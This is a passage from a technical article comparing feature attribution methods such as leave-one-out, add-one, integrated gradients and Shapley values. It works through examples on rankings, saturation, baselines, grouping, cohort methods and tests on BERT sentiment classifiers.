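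$$A_i=h(s_b+c_i)-h(s_b),\qquad L_i=h(s_x)-h(s_x-c_i),\qquad \mathrm{IG}_i=c_i\,\frac{h(s_x)-h(s_b)}{s_x-s_b}.$$

Each of these grows as cᵢ grows. In the IG formula, the fraction is the average slope of h between the two sums, which is positive and the same for every coordinate. So all three methods rank the coordinates by cᵢ, but only IG keeps the ratios of the cᵢ.

Take a classifier with log-odds of −3 at the baseline and three inputs that add 4, 2 and 1. The probability rises from 0.05 to 0.98, and the scores on the probability scale are:

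| | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

The order is the same in every row. The first input's score is twice the second's under IG, about three times the second's under add-one, and nearly five times the second's under leave-one-out.

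The last condition compares two coordinates directly and assumes no particular formula. Coordinate i dominates coordinate j if v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither, meaning that switching on i along with S always gives at least as high an output as switching on j along with S.

When S is empty, the condition becomes Aᵢ ≥ Aⱼ. When S contains all the other coordinates, it gives Lᵢ ≥ Lⱼ, because removing j leaves i in place and removing i leaves j. For the Shapley value, we can pair each switching order with the one in which i and j trade places. The effect of i in the first order minus the effect of j in the second is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) for some S, which is never negative. Averaging over all the pairs shows that i's Shapley value is at least as high as j's. The classifier above also satisfies the condition, because a larger cᵢ raises the output more in every context,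 so its Shapley values follow the same order.

Checking in full whether coordinate i dominates j takes 2ⁿ⁻² comparisons, but add-one and leave-one-out check the two extreme contexts with about 2n runs. If they disagree about i and j, neither coordinate dominates, and the order depends on what else is present. With two coordinates they can't disagree, because the only context is the empty set. With three there are only two contexts, so if the two methods agree, the Shapley value gives the same order. With more than three, agreement suggests the same order in the contexts in between but doesn't guarantee it.

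IG can violate dominance because it depends on how the function behaves between the corners. For min(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₂ at (1, 3), x₂ dominates because the output is 0.3 with x₂ alone and 0 with x₁ alone. But IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.3.

### A margin test

Real models rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, but a large enough gap between two leave-one-out scores can still guarantee that IG ranks the two coordinates in the same order. Both methods integrate the same partial derivative as coordinate i moves from bᵢ to xᵢ. When coordinate i has moved a fraction t of the way, every other coordinate j is at xⱼ under leave-one-out and at bⱼ + tuⱼ under IG, a difference of (1 − t)uⱼ.

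Let Hᵢⱼ be the largest size that the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ reaches anywhere in the box between b and x. At fraction t, the two gradients differ by at most (1 − t) times the sum of Hᵢⱼ|uⱼ| over the other coordinates. Since 1 − t integrates to ½,

$$|L_i-\mathrm{IG}_i|\;\le\;E_i=\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}H_{ij}\,|u_i u_j| .$$

So if Lᵢ − Lⱼ is greater than Eᵢ + Eⱼ, IG must also rank i above j. The same bound holds for add-one, with t in place of 1 − t.

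For example, take 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.4x₁x₃ + 0.6x₂x₃ with every input equal to 1 and a zero baseline. The leave-one-out scores are 3.4, 1.6 and 1.0, and the bounds E are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The gap of 1.8 between x₁ and x₂ is greater than the sum of their bounds, 0.5, so IG must rank them in the same order. The gap of 0.6 between x₂ and x₃ is less than the sum of their bounds, 0.8, so the bounds don't guarantee their order, although the IG scores (3.2, 1.3 and 0.5) do have the same order.

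ReLU networks have kinks where second derivatives don't exist, but a cruder bound still works. It is |uᵢ| times the difference between the largest and smallest values of ∂f/∂xᵢ in the box. For a large network, worst-case bounds like these will usually be too loose to certify much, and anyone who can compute gradients could compute IG instead. The test suits models with a known formula or known limits on how strongly their inputs interact.

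### When the order reverses

When every input to x₁x₂x₃x₄ + 0.5x₅ equals 1, removing any of the first four inputs lowers the output by 1 and removing x₅ lowers it by 0.5, so leave-one-out ranks x₅ last. IG splits the product's contribution equally among its four inputs, giving each 0.25, and ranks x₅ first with 0.5.

Leave-one-out gives each member of a group the whole joint effect J, while IG gives each of the k members J/k. A feature with an independent effect a therefore ranks below the members under leave-one-out but above them under IG whenever J lies between a and ka. This range widens as k grows.

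Both orders are correct, but for different questions. Input x₅ is the best one to remove if one has to go, because the output falls least, and the best one to keep if only one can stay, because no other input produces any output alone. Rescaling the leave-one-out scores to sum to the true total of 1.5 makes them complete but doesn't change their order. The first four inputs get ⅓ each and x₅ gets only ⅙. Averaging the add-one and leave-one-out scores, which is exact for pairwise interactions, gives all five inputs 0.5 here.

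Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃, again with every input equal to 1, either x₁ or x₂ is enough to supply most of the output:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Someone who used the leave-one-out ranking to simplify the model might delete both x₁ and x₂ because each scores zero. The output would fall from 1.3 to 0.3.

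Complete methods can disagree about order too. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) compares the Shapley value's equal split of interactions with a rule that divides each coordinate's move into small steps and treats every step as a player. With one step per coordinate, the rule gives the Shapley value, and as the steps get smaller it approaches IG. On a German credit dataset, switching from the equal split to the finer rule changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. On heart-disease data, it changed the sign of a cholesterol score. Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split's sign an error, which assumes that the finer rule is the right reference.

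The disagreement is much larger across a wider range of methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

### An advantage of one-coordinate rankings

Applying an increasing function to the model's output can't change the order of leave-one-out or add-one scores, though it can change the order of IG and Shapley scores. Each leave-one-out score subtracts a different output, f(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ), from the same f(x). Ranking the scores from highest to lowest is therefore the same as ranking those outputs from lowest to highest, and an increasing function preserves that order. The same holds for add-one scores, which rank the outputs f(xᵢ, b₋ᵢ).

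IG's ranking can change. For x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃, with every input equal to 1 and a zero baseline, squaring the output has this effect:

| | x₁ and x₂, each | x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| IG, original output | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| IG, squared output | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Leave-one-out, original output | 1 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out, squared output | 2.2 | 1.56 |

Squaring is an increasing function for positive outputs, so it doesn't change which inputs the model scores higher. But by the chain rule, it multiplies the gradient at each point of IG's path by twice the output there, which gives more weight to the end of the path. The product x₁x₂ rises mostly near the end, so the IG scores of x₁ and x₂ overtake that of x₃. The Shapley values equal the IG scores in both rows, so their order reverses too. Leave-one-out keeps its order, although the ratio between its scores falls from 1.67 to 1.41.

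The choice of output scale is often arbitrary, but leave-one-out gives the same ranking for a class probability, its logarithm and its log-odds because all three rise and fall together. With more than two classes, the ranking can differ for the raw score that a classifier computes for a class before converting scores to probabilities. The probability also depends on the other classes' scores, so removing an input can move the class's raw score and its probability in opposite directions.

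The guarantee covers only signed scores, but people often rank by absolute value. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.80 without word A and rises to 0.97 without word B. The leave-one-out scores are 0.10 for A and −0.07 for B, so A has the larger effect. On the log-odds scale, the scores are 0.81 and −1.28, so B has the larger effect. The guarantee still holds within the positive scores and within the negative scores, so ranking the two groups separately avoids the problem.

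### The baseline can change the order

Changing the baseline can change the order of scores under every method in this family. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), every method gives a tie with the baseline (0, 0). With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ already has its baseline value and scores 0, while x₂ scores 1. With the baseline (0, 1), x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The output is 0 at all three baselines, so the total to divide is 1 each time and cannot be used to detect the change in order.

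Some of the conditions above depend on the baseline. The function x₁x₂ is a single product of displacements, u₁u₂, when measured from (0, 0), but from (1, 0) it becomes u₂ + u₁u₂, which mixes an independent effect with an interaction and is no longer homogeneous. Additive models and increasing functions of a weighted sum keep their form for any baseline. All the methods therefore agree on the order of scores for these functions at any given baseline, though that order can differ between baselines.

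### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Methods can agree on a ranking that does not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about a model's behaviour near the actual input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether raising a credit score slightly would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a classifier reacts to small changes in the watermark on an X-ray.

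Bilodeau and colleagues treated each question as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature near x" and "it falls". A test's specificity is how reliably it keeps the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is how reliably it rejects the first when the second is true. Tossing a biased coin can achieve any pair of values that sum to 1. They proved that no test that relies only on a complete and linear attribution method can guarantee a higher sum. Their linearity condition is weak. It requires only that each feature in an additive model gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model.

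The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough, which is easily true of ReLU networks. The result is worst-case, so the scores could still be informative about some trained networks.

A model with one input shows how the proof works. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One function rises steadily from 1 to 2, while another rises from 1 to 3 at the halfway point and then falls to 2. By completeness, both get a score of 1, but near the input the first is rising and the second is falling. Any local behaviour can be combined with any score by bending the function somewhere between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input.

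Leave-one-out and add-one are incomplete, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but its counterexample still applies. With a single input, both equal f(x) − f(b), as any complete score does, so they also give 1 for both functions. The counterexample extends to rankings too, because sums of such functions can combine any order of scores with any local behaviour. The methods all agree on additive models, but even there their shared ranking can be useless for predicting the effect of a small change.

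Other papers misdescribe the theorem. It limits what a user can infer from the scores, and IG satisfies both of its axioms, but Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says it shows that linear models can't capture functions with many linear pieces, although the construction needs only two outside the neighbourhood. The paper also has its own impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring such features as a group.

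Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at less extreme cases. They showed that for models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and suitable baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from that of the slope at x = 1 for 25% to 50% of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. IG and SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value, predicted the effects about as well as random guessing on almost every dataset. Plain gradients often did better on tabular data, but not on images. They did not test leave-one-out. The choice of baseline mattered for IG, and they saw no way to know the right one in advance.

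However, leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing one coordinate for any model, which a complete score can get wrong. For x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, the IG and Shapley scores of x₁ are zero, but removing x₁ raises the output from 2 to 3.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival results. Rerunning the analysis without the criterion would test that directly. Testing the removal of several criteria at once would need a separate run, because removing them one at a time can miss redundancy among them.

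Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that users should define the question and then query the model repeatedly. They estimate that, for models whose output changes no faster than their input, about 20,000 runs would detect whether 5% changes in ten watermark pixels change the output by 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Their formula for one feature implies that five runs would be enough for a single pixel.

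### Keeping only the orderings that models agree on

A feature ranking can be correct for one model and still be a poor guide to what the model describes, because several models can fit the same data about equally well and rank the features differently. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) proposed reporting only the orderings that all of these models share.

Laberge and colleagues first trained five networks on data from a formula in which x₁ and x₂ play identical roles, x₃ matters less and x₄ has no effect. All five fitted well. At a point where x₁ and x₂ were equal, x₂ had a higher Shapley score than x₁ in four of the networks and in the average of all five (4.65 against 3.90). In the fifth network, which had the second-lowest error, x₁ scored highest. They would therefore rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃ but not against each other, and would drop x₄ because its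 score is positive in some networks and negative in others.

The full method replaces the five networks with every model of a given type whose error is below a chosen tolerance. Features are compared only if their attribution scores φ have the same sign in every model, and feature j ranks above feature i only if |φⱼ| ≥ |φᵢ| in all of them. The result is a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked. Every ordering it contains also holds for the average model, so the method can omit rankings that averaging would give but cannot add new ones.

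For some types of model, one can check every acceptable model by finding the largest value that |φᵢ| − |φⱼ| takes among them and confirming that it is not positive. The acceptable additive regression models form an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and a formula gives this largest value. Laberge and colleagues also solved the problem for kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks in general.

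They applied the additive version to house prices, using 15 features and accepting models with an error no more than $200 above the lowest achievable. The cheapest house had sold for $52,000, and the accepted models predicted between $40,000 and $83,000 for it. In all of these models, poor overall quality and a very small first floor were the most important reasons for the low price. The best-fitting model also gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative score, but the sign was different in some of the others, so this feature was excluded.

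Laberge and colleagues developed this partial order for complete scores such as the Shapley value, but its definition doesn't use completeness, so it would work equally well for leave-one-out. It ranks features by absolute value, so comparisons between positive and negative features could change if the model predicted the logarithm of the price. One could also require agreement across baselines instead of models. For x₁x₂, no strict ordering would hold across the three baselines above.

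A looser tolerance admits more models, and they share fewer orderings, so the user has to choose how cautious to be. To explain why one particular bank's model refused a loan, the orderings from other models are irrelevant.

### Uses that need amounts

Even a reliable ranking isn't enough for some users. Large American banks forecast credit losses for regulators and for their accounts, and each forecast differs from the last because the loans, the economic scenario, the models and the managers' adjustments have all changed. Mei and Lin (2026) describe the task of explaining that difference in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. The earlier run is the baseline, and the amounts attributed to the input changes must add up to the whole difference.

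Suppose, to take an invented example, that a loss forecast is the product of three numbers. The probability of default rises from 1% to 2%, the share of a loan lost in a default from 40% to 60%, and the amount lent from $100 million to $130 million. The forecast loss rises from $0.40 million to $1.56 million, an increase of $1.16 million:

| $ million | Default probability | Share lost | Amount lent | Sum |
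|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1.66 |
| Shapley value and IG | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.16 |

The order is the same in every row. The inputs grow by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.3, and in a product the larger factor raises the result more in every context, so dominance holds. An analyst who only wants to know which change to investigate first could use any row. But the add-one scores add up to $0.44 million less than the actual increase, and the leave-one-out scores add up to $0.50 million more.

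Banks commonly use what Mei and Lin call a walk. The analyst replaces one input at a time, keeps each replacement in place, and records the change at every step. These changes always sum to the total, but the amount attributed to each input depends on the order of replacement. In the example, the analyst attributes $0.40 million to the default probability when replacing it first and $0.78 million when replacing it last.

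The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. With five groups of inputs, it takes 30 forecast runs beyond the two that already exist, and with 20 separate inputs, it takes over a million. IG would take less computation but often can't be applied. Two versions of a computer program have no halfway point between them, and forecasting systems often sort quantities into bands, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

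Mei and Lin compare the methods' rules and the computation they require, but do not test them on bank data. For large numbers of inputs, one option they describe is averaging over a random sample of walks. With 20 inputs, 50 walks would take at most 950 extra runs. The amounts would sum exactly to the change in the forecast, although each would carry some sampling error.

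## What changes as the number of coordinates grows

Each added input doubles the number of on/off combinations, so 30 inputs have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The add-one scores use 31 of these, the baseline and the 30 combinations with a single input on. The leave-one-out scores use another 31, the combination with every input on and the 30 with a single input off. Neither set of scores depends on the model's output when 2 to 28 inputs are on, so two models can have identical one-coordinate scores and still differ anywhere in that range.

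Modellers in engineering and climate science meet the same problem in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one input at a time, and *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) repeats it. If you start at the centre of a cube with sides of length 1 and move each input by ½ on its own, every point you reach lies on the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, leaving the rest unexplored. In the 2019 paper, Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed 280 highly cited papers and judged that 42% failed to explore the input space properly.

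One-coordinate scores start from a corner of the cube instead of its centre, and their test points enclose even less of its volume. In ten dimensions, the baseline and the ten add-one points enclose less than a millionth of it. But volume can't explain why IG is preferable, because IG's path is a line and has no volume. Sensitivity analysis studies how the output varies over all plausible inputs, while attribution divides the difference between two particular outputs among the coordinates, so what matters is whether the path crosses the region where the output changes.

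### Inputs that need or replace each other

An AND of k inputs outputs 1 only if every input is on, and an OR outputs 1 if at least one is. A threshold function outputs 1 if at least m are on, for some m between 2 and k − 1. IG also requires outputs for inputs that are partly on, which come from the multilinear version of each function. This is the polynomial that matches the function at every on/off combination and in which no input has a power above 1. For AND it is x₁x₂⋯xₖ, and for OR it is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − xₖ).

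| Score of each input | AND | OR | At least m of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |

IG splits AND's single product equally, giving each of the k inputs 1/k. For OR, the derivative with respect to each input at a fraction α of the way along IG's path is (1 − α)^(k−1), which also integrates to 1/k. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) proved in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* that IG and the Shapley value agree for any product h(x₁)⋯h(xₖ) that applies the same smooth function h to each input. This covers both cases, since h(x) = x gives AND and h(x) = 1 − x gives 1 minus OR.

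With 1,000 inputs, the leave-one-out scores of an AND sum to 1,000, although the total change in output is only 1. The same is true of the add-one scores of an OR. Comparing the two sets of scores shows both problems, because the sets differ widely. The comparison doesn't show the problem with the threshold function, where both sets are zero and so is their average. This can happen with only three inputs. If the function needs any two of them, adding one to the baseline changes nothing, and neither does removing one from the full input.

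Some error is unavoidable when scores for single inputs are used to predict the effect of many inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* adds up the scores of the inputs in a subset, compares the result with the actual effect of inserting or deleting that subset, and sums the errors over all subsets. Even with the best possible scores, this total grows roughly exponentially with the number of inputs. But the number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the typical error can still shrink. For an AND of 100 inputs, deleting one or more inputs lowers the output by 1. Giving every input a score of 0.02 predicts this drop with an average error of only about 0.08, because most subsets have close to 50 members. For a typical subset, the leave-one-out scores (1 per input) predict a drop of about 50, and the IG scores (0.01 per input) predict a drop of about 0.5.

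### A saturated model with 1,000 inputs

Real classifiers rarely compute an exact AND or OR, but many have an output that is flat at both ends. Suppose a model takes the average x̄ of 1,000 inputs and converts it into a probability:

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(20(\bar x-0.5)\big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

Every input moves from 0 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995. The inputs are interchangeable, so IG and the Shapley value give each one about 0.001.

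Removing one input lowers the average from 1 to 0.999 and the log-odds from 10 to 9.98. The probability falls by only 9.2 × 10⁻⁷, about a thousandth of the IG score. The add-one score is equally small because the curve is symmetric about its middle. All 1,000 leave-one-out scores sum to less than 0.001, but the total change in probability to be attributed is 0.9999. About three quarters of the rise in probability occurs as the average goes from 0.4 to 0.6. IG moves all the inputs together, so its path crosses this range, while the one-coordinate paths stay on the flat ends of the curve.

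The scores are still in the right order, because the output is an increasing function of a weighted sum, and here their ratios are nearly right too. If one input counted double, removing it would lower the log-odds by 0.04 instead of 0.02, and its leave-one-out score would be 2.02 times the others'. In the three-input classifier of the previous section, leave-one-out turned a ratio of 2 into nearly 5, because each input moved the log-odds by 1 or more. When each of many inputs moves the log-odds only slightly, the output is almost linear in the log-odds over each move, so all the scores shrink by almost the same factor.

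These comparisons assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, the standard 32-bit format, values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A score of 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ is only about 15 of these steps, so inputs whose scores differ by a few percent can tie. In half precision, a 16-bit format used to run large models faster, the steps just below 1 are about 0.0005. The probability rounds to exactly 1 with or without the input, so all 1,000 leave-one-out scores are zero. Rounding only the final output does not erase the add-one scores, because half precision has much finer steps near 0 than near 1.

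Working with log-odds helps, but rounding still affects the score. Half precision stores 9.98 as about 9.977, which gives a score of 0.023 instead of 0.02. bfloat16, which is also 16-bit but less precise, rounds 9.98 to 10, so the score is zero again.

Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, measured how early a real image classifier saturates. For one image, the target class's probability was already 0.83 a quarter of the way along IG's path from the baseline, and it was 0.89 at the image itself.

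### What the scores cost

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Computing leave-one-out scores for all of them takes 150,529 forward passes, meaning runs of the model on an input. Each IG step computes one gradient, using a forward pass and then a backward pass that works back through the network to find the derivatives. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so each step takes about as long as three forward passes. Bhat and Raychowdhury put the usual number of steps at 200 to 1,000. Even if IG uses 1,000 steps, leave-one-out takes about 50 times as long for this image.

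IG also needs fewer steps if they are spaced unevenly along the path. Bhat and Raychowdhury divide the path into a few intervals, measure how much the probability changes in each, and give more steps to the intervals where it changes more. This made IG 2.6 to 3.6 times faster for the same completeness gap, and the extra measurements took at most 3.2% of the running time.

For n coordinates, one-coordinate scores take less compute than a path integral with m steps when n + 1 is less than about 3m. Leave-one-out on a 30-word sentence takes 31 forward passes, about as much compute as ten gradients, so it takes less compute than a path integral with more than about ten steps. Leave-one-out is also the method to use when a model has no gradients. For differentiable models, a score computed from one gradient can estimate it.

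### Grouping pixels and words

People usually reduce the number of forward passes by scoring groups of pixels. Dividing a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 coordinates, so leave-one-out takes 197 forward passes. Those passes still cover almost none of the 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) combinations of patches.

Grouping changes the leave-one-out scores more than one might expect. For the saturated model, the scores are:

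| Division of the 1,000 inputs | Leave-one-out, each group | IG, each group | Sum of leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single inputs | 0.0000009 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 4 groups of 250 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 2 groups of 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With two groups, the completeness gap disappears because removing half of the inputs takes the model exactly to the middle of its curve. Someone who tried only this division would find no interaction between the halves and might wrongly conclude that the model was additive.

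The IG score of a group is the sum of its members' IG scores. If the members move together, the path is still the same line, and the chain rule adds up their separate contributions to the change in output. One can therefore compute IG once for every pixel and add the scores over patches of any shape. Leave-one-out scores don't add up this way, so the method has to be run again for each new grouping. In the table, the leave-one-out score of a group of 100 is about three times the sum of its members' scores. Shapley values don't add up in general either. In the study-room model, the desk and lamp have Shapley values of 0.67 each, but when they are treated as a single coordinate, their value is 1.

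A group score also hides differences within the group. If one pixel raises the output by 2 and another in the same patch lowers it by 2, the patch can score zero. If a patch boundary cuts through an eye and the model can recognise the eye from either half, the two patches are redundant, and leave-one-out can give both low scores.

*Sum-of-Parts* proves that groups of coordinates can eliminate the prediction error for a sum of products if each product has its own group. These groups may have to overlap. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} each match one product, but they share x₂. Patches on a grid can't share a pixel, and without overlap, the only group that contains both products is the whole input. The paper's method therefore learns the groups from data and lets them overlap.

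A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a word is already a group of coordinates. Leave-one-out replaces the whole vector at once. IG scores each number separately, and people then add up the scores for each word.

### Inputs the model never met in training

*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives examples of impossible records that can result from mixing values from two real ones, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, or a person who graduated from high school before being born. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model that makes unfair predictions for real people can pass as fair because of its predictions for the mixed records that two popular explanation methods use.

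As the number of coordinates grows, the nearly blank inputs used for the add-one score become less realistic, because the one actual value in each makes up a smaller part of the input. For an image with 150,528 coordinates, the add-one score measures how a classifier responds to a speck on a black background, which may have little to do with how it recognises a dog.

With a black baseline, IG's blends are darkened copies of the image. Bhat and Raychowdhury note that the content is unrecognisable near the baseline, though a camera could still produce images that dark. By contrast, halving a word's vector usually gives a vector that belongs to no word, and a yes/no variable has no natural halfway value.

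Leave-one-out inputs get closer to the original as the number of coordinates grows. This makes the model's outputs more trustworthy but the scores smaller. A missing pixel's colour is usually clear from its neighbours, so the model loses almost no information. Occluding a larger patch removes more information but leaves a black square that the model may treat as an object.

### Replacing artificial inputs with real ones

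Mase and colleagues recommend cohort Shapley, which uses only records that exist. The user decides when two values of a variable count as similar. For a set of variables S, v(S) is the average output over all records that are similar to the target record on every variable in S. This is the average over the whole dataset when S is empty, and usually just the target's own output when S contains every variable. The Shapley formula divides the difference between these two values among the variables.

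Like other methods that rely on correlations in the data, cohort Shapley can give a score to a variable the model ignores. Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage for checking fairness, for example when asking whether race matters to a crime-risk score that doesn't include it.

With many variables, leave-one-out scores become uninformative for cohorts. For example, a dataset might have 2,000 molecules, each described by 1,024 yes/no features. Unless another molecule matches the target on 1,023 of them, the cohort contains only the target before and after dropping a feature, so every leave-one-out score is zero. Add-one scores still work because many molecules share any one common feature value with the target. The exact Shapley value cannot feasibly be computed because it requires averages for 2¹⁰²⁴ sets.

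Hama and colleagues developed a version of IG that takes far less computation. It gradually reduces the weights of dissimilar records instead of excluding them outright. Each variable j has a setting zⱼ between 0 and 1, and a record's weight is the product of (1 − zⱼ) over the variables on which it differs from the target. IG follows the weighted average as all the settings rise together from 0 to 1. It differentiates only the weights, so the model doesn't need gradients.

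The numerator and denominator of a weighted average are both multilinear here, and IG equals the Shapley value for multilinear functions. Their ratio is generally not multilinear, but it comes close when the other records have almost no weight left, because the denominator is then almost exactly 1. Hama and colleagues assume that each of the n other records differs from the target on at least a fraction a of the d variables. They prove that, for randomly chosen settings, the probability that the other records' total weight is at least ε is no more than

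$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\lfloor ad\rfloor/4},$$

where the brackets round ad down to a whole number. The bound becomes tiny when d is much larger than log n. With 2,000 records, 1,024 variables, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.3%. With 16 variables and 2,000 records it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem supports IG less than it appears to, because it concerns randomly chosen settings, while IG uses only the line on which all settings are equal. That line starts with every record at full weight. If each of the 2,000 other records differs from the target on 102 variables, their total weight falls to 0.01 about 11% of the way along, and the weighted average has by then almost reached the target's own output. Nearly all of the change that IG divides among the variables therefore occurs in that first 11%, where the approximation may fail.

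Hama and colleagues tested the agreement directly on particle collisions recorded at CERN, where 16 variables are few enough to compute the exact cohort Shapley values. A neural network predicted the combined mass of two electrons from their energies, momenta and charges, and values counted as similar if they were within 10% of the variable's range. To judge a ranking, they introduced the variables one at a time from the highest score to the lowest, plotted the cohort's average output, and measured the area between this curve and a straight line. A larger area means a better ranking. A deletion test did the same with the variables in reverse order. The averages over 2,000 held-out collisions were:

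| Ranking by | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cohort Shapley | 10.21 | 9.18 |
| IG version of cohort Shapley | 9.73 | 8.84 |
| Ordinary IG | 2.26 | 2.19 |
| Random order | −0.46 | 0.41 |

The IG version reached 95% of the exact method's area on insertion and 96% on deletion, although the theorem gives no guarantee for 16 variables. The test measures only how well the scores rank the variables, so the sizes of the scores could differ by more. The low result for ordinary IG also depends heavily on the choice of test. When Hama and colleagues repeated the insertion test with mixed inputs instead of cohorts, ordinary IG scored 18.3, while the exact cohort method scored 5.8 and its IG version 6.1.

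They then explained how readily each of the 2,000 molecules dissolves in fat compared with water. They had no exact values, so they compared the IG version with cohort Shapley estimates from random sampling. The IG version took half a second per molecule and scored 0.32 on insertion. Sampling scored 0.05 in the same time and 0.15 after 75 seconds. It probably scored lower because, in a random order of 1,024 features, the cohort shrinks to the target alone long before the end, and every later feature contributes zero.

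## Tests on text and image classifiers

IG blends every word of a sentence with the baseline at once, so most of its path consists of inputs that don't correspond to any actual sentence. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that such a blend could mean something different from the original sentence, and proposes blending one word at a time while the others keep their actual values.

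### Sequential Integrated Gradients

To score word i, the method starts from the sentence with that word replaced by the mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. BERT and similar language models learn during training to guess the words behind such symbols. The method then moves word i in a straight line from the mask token's vector m to the word's own vector. Writing x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sentence with word i masked, the score of the word's j-th component is

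$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}=(x_{ij}-m_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\big(x^{(i)}+\alpha(x-x^{(i)})\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The word's score is the sum over its components, and the last step divides it by the norm of all the words' scores. Before that division, the score equals f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾), the word's leave-one-out score with the mask token as baseline, because only that word changes along the path. Enguehard presents this as a form of completeness for each word, and notes that the words' scores don't generally add up to the total for the sentence. This equality also means that masking each word in turn gives the exact values without integration. For a sentence of 25 words, masking takes 26 forward passes, while integrating with 50 steps per word takes 1,250 gradient computations.

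An appendix to the paper incorrectly claims that the method can give different scores to two identical words when the function treats them alike. If x₁ = x₂ and f is symmetric, then f(mask, x₂) = f(x₁, mask), so the two leave-one-out scores are equal.

### Results on film reviews

Enguehard tested the method on BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and a variant called RoBERTa. Each model classified film reviews from three datasets, SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, as positive or negative. The experimental design came from Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, who used three measures:

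- Log-odds is the average change in the logarithm of the predicted class's probability when the top 20% of words are masked. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the average fall in that probability after removing the top 20% of words. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the average fall after keeping only the top 20%. Lower is better.

For BERT on SST2, whose sentences average about 25 words, the results were:

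| Method | Steps per path | Gradients for 25 words | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| IG | 250 | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.055 |
| Sequential IG | 10 | 250 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 | 4.93 |
| Sequential IG | 50 | 1,250 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 | 4.82 |

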